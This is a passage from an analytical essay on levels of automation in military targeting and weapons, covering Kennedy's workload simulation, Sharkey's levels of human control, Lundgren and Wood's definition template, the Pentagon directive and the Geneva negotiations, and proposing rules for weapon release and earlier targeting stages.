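The same number means different things in different lists. At Kennedy's decision level 7, the software recommends one option and the person answers yes or no. At level 7 of the 2000 list, the computer acts and then informs the person. A regulation that banned "level 7" without naming the list could be banning either a prompt on a screen or a weapon that fires by itself. The numbers are also not equivalent across stages. Kennedy took many of his descriptions from a scale by NASA engineers, who warned that a 5 for acting does not carry the same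 costs or training needs as a 5 for interpreting.

For the defence of the vehicle, Kennedy proposed the following changes.

| Task | Existing design | Kennedy's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and identify a threat | The commander does it | Level 3: software runs the sensors and makes a basic analysis; the commander sees all the data and interprets it |
| Track the threat | The commander does it | No change, because watching the software would take as much effort |
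| Choose a weapon and ammunition | The commander does it | Level 7: software recommends, and the commander answers yes or no |
| Arm the weapon | One button press | Software asks whether to arm it |
| Fire | One button press | No change |
| Report to headquarters | The commander types a message | Software writes and sends the report unless the commander stops it |

He then simulated an hour of combat eleven times with each design. The simulation scores the commander's workload, with scores above 60 counted as high and scores above 100 as very high. With the new design, the share of time above 60 fell from 56% to 44%, and the share above 100 fell from 35% to 25%. The average peak fell from 468 to 400, but the difference was not statistically significant.

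Even with the improvements, the commander spent a quarter of the hour under very high workload. Kennedy warns against concluding from the results that two soldiers are enough. The simulation left out sleep, heat, cold and the lifting of ammunition and supplies, and it covered only one hour, while the Army expected missions to last 72. He also ran more than 250 simulations, many of them to get the model to produce sensible results, so the figures are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a forecast.

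The simulation measures workload but not mistakes, which is a more serious limitation for the control of weapons. A commander who approves every recommendation without checking it has a very low workload, so an army that used this measure alone to justify a smaller crew could favour a design that encourages people to approve bad targets. Kennedy knew that workload was only one test and wanted later trials with prototypes to examine complacency and situation awareness. He also warned that automated identification could lead crews to attack their own side. The Pentagon cancelled the vehicles in 2009.

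The number of soldiers was also an input to the method, not a result. Kennedy, a colleague and their professor had earlier applied the four-stage model to a warship, after the professor asked for a gun control system that "one person or less" could operate. They concluded that one sailor could handle the ship's defence against both boats and aircraft. A designer who starts from a fixed crew size has to keep raising the level of automation until the workload fits, even if that makes some levels too high for the crew to catch errors.

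### Sharkey's levels of human control

Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, started from what a person needs to judge a target. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* gives diplomats five levels and states which ones they should accept.

| Sharkey's level | Who does what | His verdict | Nearest of the ten levels (2000 list) |
|---|---|---|---|
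| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | 1 |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | 5 |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time for a veto | Unacceptable | 6 |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks alone | Unacceptable | 7 or above |

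The verdicts rest on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. When people think fast, they resolve ambiguous cases without noticing the ambiguity. For example, they may see men loading rakes onto a truck and immediately take them for fighters loading rifles. They also fail to consider what evidence they are missing. A man firing a rifle looks hostile until the observer sees the wolf among his goats. Slow thinking can correct such errors, but stress, distraction and time pressure easily disrupt it.

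This explains his distrust of ranked target lists. A ranking is in effect a suggestion, and people who are thinking fast tend to accept suggestions, so an officer may take the top target unless there is enough time and attention to consider the others. The battlefield experiment supports his view, since wrong rankings misled people even though they could see every option.

For level 3, Sharkey cites an experiment by Cummings in which operators supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. Their accuracy fell significantly when they had to approve the computer's recommendations and the recommendations were wrong. His example for level 4, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, is weaker because the crew that hit the Tornado seems to have decided to fire, which is closer to approving an attack than to vetoing one too late.

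Sharkey's scale has a gap when software filters the options before a person chooses carefully among them. In the invented example from earlier, software has kept 258 of 10,000 objects and hidden the rest. The reviewer sees the 258 in random order, has almost two minutes and the original footage for each, and chooses which to attack. This is level 2 with real deliberation, so the scale allows it. But the reviewer can't recover the 40 valid targets that the software missed, however long they deliberate, because those targets are not on the screen.

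Sharkey also sets out five conditions for human control, which cover more problems. The person who starts an attack should be fully aware of the target area, be able to notice changes, take an active mental part, have enough time and be able to call the attack off quickly. The first condition would rule out a cropped image that hides a bus beside the target. But it covers only the surroundings of a specific attack, so it would not apply to a launcher two streets away that the filter had removed. It also works only if somebody knows that the picture is incomplete.

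The scale can be too strict as well. Suppose the software shows the same 258 objects one at a time and asks the reviewer to approve or reject each. The reviewer still has the footage and the two minutes, but this is level 3, which Sharkey rejects. A manufacturer could move the system to level 2 by showing two targets at a time instead of one, although this would do little to improve the reviewer's judgement.

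His ban on level 3 still makes sense as a precaution, as long as nobody treats level 2 as proof that a person is in control. A reviewer who gets two minutes per target today may get less when the commander wants more targets, and a yes-or-no prompt is easy to answer quickly.

### A level for each named function

The philosophers Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood think arguments over a single definition of autonomous weapons have slowed diplomacy. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood 2026), a draft from November, offers a template instead. It starts from a machine-based weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Whoever writes the definition then specifies the level of autonomy, which functions have it and, where relevant, whether the weapon targets people or objects and whether its designers meant it to kill.

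They suggest using the six steps of a US targeting model as the functions: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They point out that software which tracks a target a person has already identified is much less worrying than software which finds the target and leaves the tracking to a person, though a single label such as "partly autonomous" would cover both.

Under the template, a basic Ukrainian attack drone of the kind described in the previous section is autonomous in tracking and engaging, while the Harpy is also autonomous in finding and targeting. A treaty could restrict the Harpy and permit the drone without first settling which of them counts as an autonomous weapon. The words "if properly functioning" close another loophole, since a weapon would otherwise fall outside the definition whenever it broke down.

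The template still needs a scale. Its sample wording sets one level, n, for all the listed functions, and Lundgren and Wood leave the drafter to define n. A workable version would need a separate level for each function and something like Kennedy's fifty descriptions. States could then argue about each level and about which function a system performs, because software that sorts vehicles by threat might be finding targets or choosing them.

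Lundgren and Wood aim to clarify the debate and take no position on which weapons states should allow, so a completed definition would still need an accompanying limit. Like a stage profile, the definition would also leave out how carefully anyone reviews the output.

Their scheme does offer a way to regulate software that only nominates targets. Such software falls outside their basic definition of a weapon because it does not engage anything. But they also define an autonomous system more broadly, as a machine that pursues an assigned goal without further human input. A state could use that definition to write a rule for systems with autonomy in finding and targeting.

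### The Pentagon's directive and the Geneva text

The US definition of an autonomous weapon given in the previous section comes from Directive 3000.09, the military's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the 2023 version, a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself is autonomous even if an operator can override it, so the definition covers the decision and action stages together. The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons. Their software may find targets, point them out to an operator and rank them, but the operator must select which ones to attack. These weapons must also allow for appropriate human judgement, but they normally don't need the senior-level review required for autonomous weapons. A planning tool such as Maven, which passes proposals to a staff and is not part of any weapon, probably falls outside the directive.

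In Geneva, a group of government experts has been negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. According to Lundgren and Wood, the group's 2026 report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with fatal results, without intervention by the person operating it. Identification belongs to the analysis stage, so this definition includes one more stage than the US definition. The added stage does not make it broader, because a weapon has to perform all three functions to qualify. The definition excludes software that identifies and selects targets but leaves the attack to an aircrew.

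The table applies both definitions, and Sharkey's scale, to systems from earlier sections.

| System | US definition, 2023 | Geneva definition, 2026 | Sharkey's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy in autonomous mode | Covered | Covered | 5 |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Covered | Probably covered, unless the chance of a veto counts as intervention | 4 |
| Attack drone that follows a pilot's mark | Not covered; semi-autonomous | Not covered | 1, but the pilot can't call it off once the link is cut |
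| Lavender, by the officers' account | Not covered | Not covered | 3 |
| Maven in 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | 2 or 3, depending on whether officers choose from a list or accept each target |

Parts of the Geneva text concern people rather than machines. *Box V* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, welcomes a paragraph stating that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. That principle would suit target-nominating software well, but the negotiations are about lethal autonomous weapons, so it would presumably bind states only in relation to those. *Box IV* (2026), another statement by the group, asks delegates to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the opening of a list of requirements, because the group wants the text to become binding law.

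None of it is binding yet. On 21 November 2026, a conference of the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

### The case for a narrow rule at weapon release

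A rule about the last step is fairly clear to apply, because an investigator can usually tell whether a person ordered an attack more easily than whether an officer thought hard enough about a list. The tactical director's order in 2003 shows that even this can be unclear, but such cases should be rare if the weapon requires a specific command to fire. The rule would also keep the safe default of level 5, at which nothing fires if the operator does nothing.

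Compliance is also easier to check at this stage. An inspector can test whether a weapon fires without the command, and an army can record who gave it. The test has limits, because a crew may be able to change the mode from a menu after the inspector leaves. But it doesn't require a state to open its intelligence files, which a check on target selection probably would.

In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution that called for negotiations. About 100 supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Parties to the Geneva treaty decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. More than ten years of talks about weapons that attack by themselves have not produced a binding rule, so a proposal to regulate intelligence software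 as well would have even less chance of being accepted. The US military already uses a definition close to the Geneva one, which at least gives negotiators a starting point.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants rules that go beyond requiring a command. A news report says it would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest. A ban on weapons that target people would be easier to apply than a limit based on level of autonomy, because a manufacturer has to decide what its software will detect. Under this proposal, a Harpy that attacks only radars would be legal but restricted.

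A narrow rule would cover the Harpy and Patriot's automatic mode. It would not have affected the attacks on people whose names Israeli officers say they approved in 20 seconds, or the attack on the school in Minab, because humans ordered those attacks.

### Rules for the earlier stages

Most of the errors in the cases so far began in sensing or assessment, so rules for those stages could prevent deaths that a rule about the final command would not. These rules would have to cover evidence, because limiting the level of automation would work poorly at these stages. Software that combines thousands of radar returns is highly automated but mostly harmless, while a much simpler filter may hide a bus from operators.

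For any software that can put a person or a building on a target list, an armed force could require the following:

- Staff measure how many items on the list are wrong at the threshold in use, and measure again whenever someone changes the threshold.
- Reviewers can switch the filter off, and somebody regularly examines a sample of what it removed.
- Each item shows the date and origin of the information behind it. This might have exposed the old entry for the school in Minab.
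- Testers add known mistakes to the list and record what share the reviewers approve.

All of these measures can fail. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted mistakes, and a date on the screen helps only if someone has time to read it. A minimum time per target would be even easier to defeat, since a tired officer can wait two minutes without opening the footage. But a commander who had these figures would know whether the final approval was catching any mistakes.

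Armed forces could attach rules on evidence to the stages of an existing targeting process. *Autonomous Systems*, a collection edited by Williams and Scharre and published by a NATO command, includes a chapter on the alliance's process by the Dutch marine officer Mark Roorda. According to the book's preface, people answer the legal, ethical and operational questions at each stage before anyone deploys a weapon. Armed forces would still need staff to apply the rules, and the US teams that check for civilian harm had lost most of their staff before the Minab strike.

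The strongest objection to a treaty on the earlier stages is that it would be very hard to verify, because no army will show an opponent how it finds targets. A state that obeyed the treaty might suspect that its enemies did not. A rule broad enough to cover Lavender might also cover any spreadsheet with a column of scores. Limiting the rule to outputs that can lead to an attack would narrow its scope, although staff may not know in advance which outputs will.

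These difficulties are much smaller within one country. A parliament can require its own armed forces to keep the error figures and show them to auditors with security clearance, without needing the agreement of Russia or any other country. It therefore makes sense to seek an international rule for weapon release and national rules for the earlier stages, and to start on the national rules without waiting for the Geneva talks to finish.
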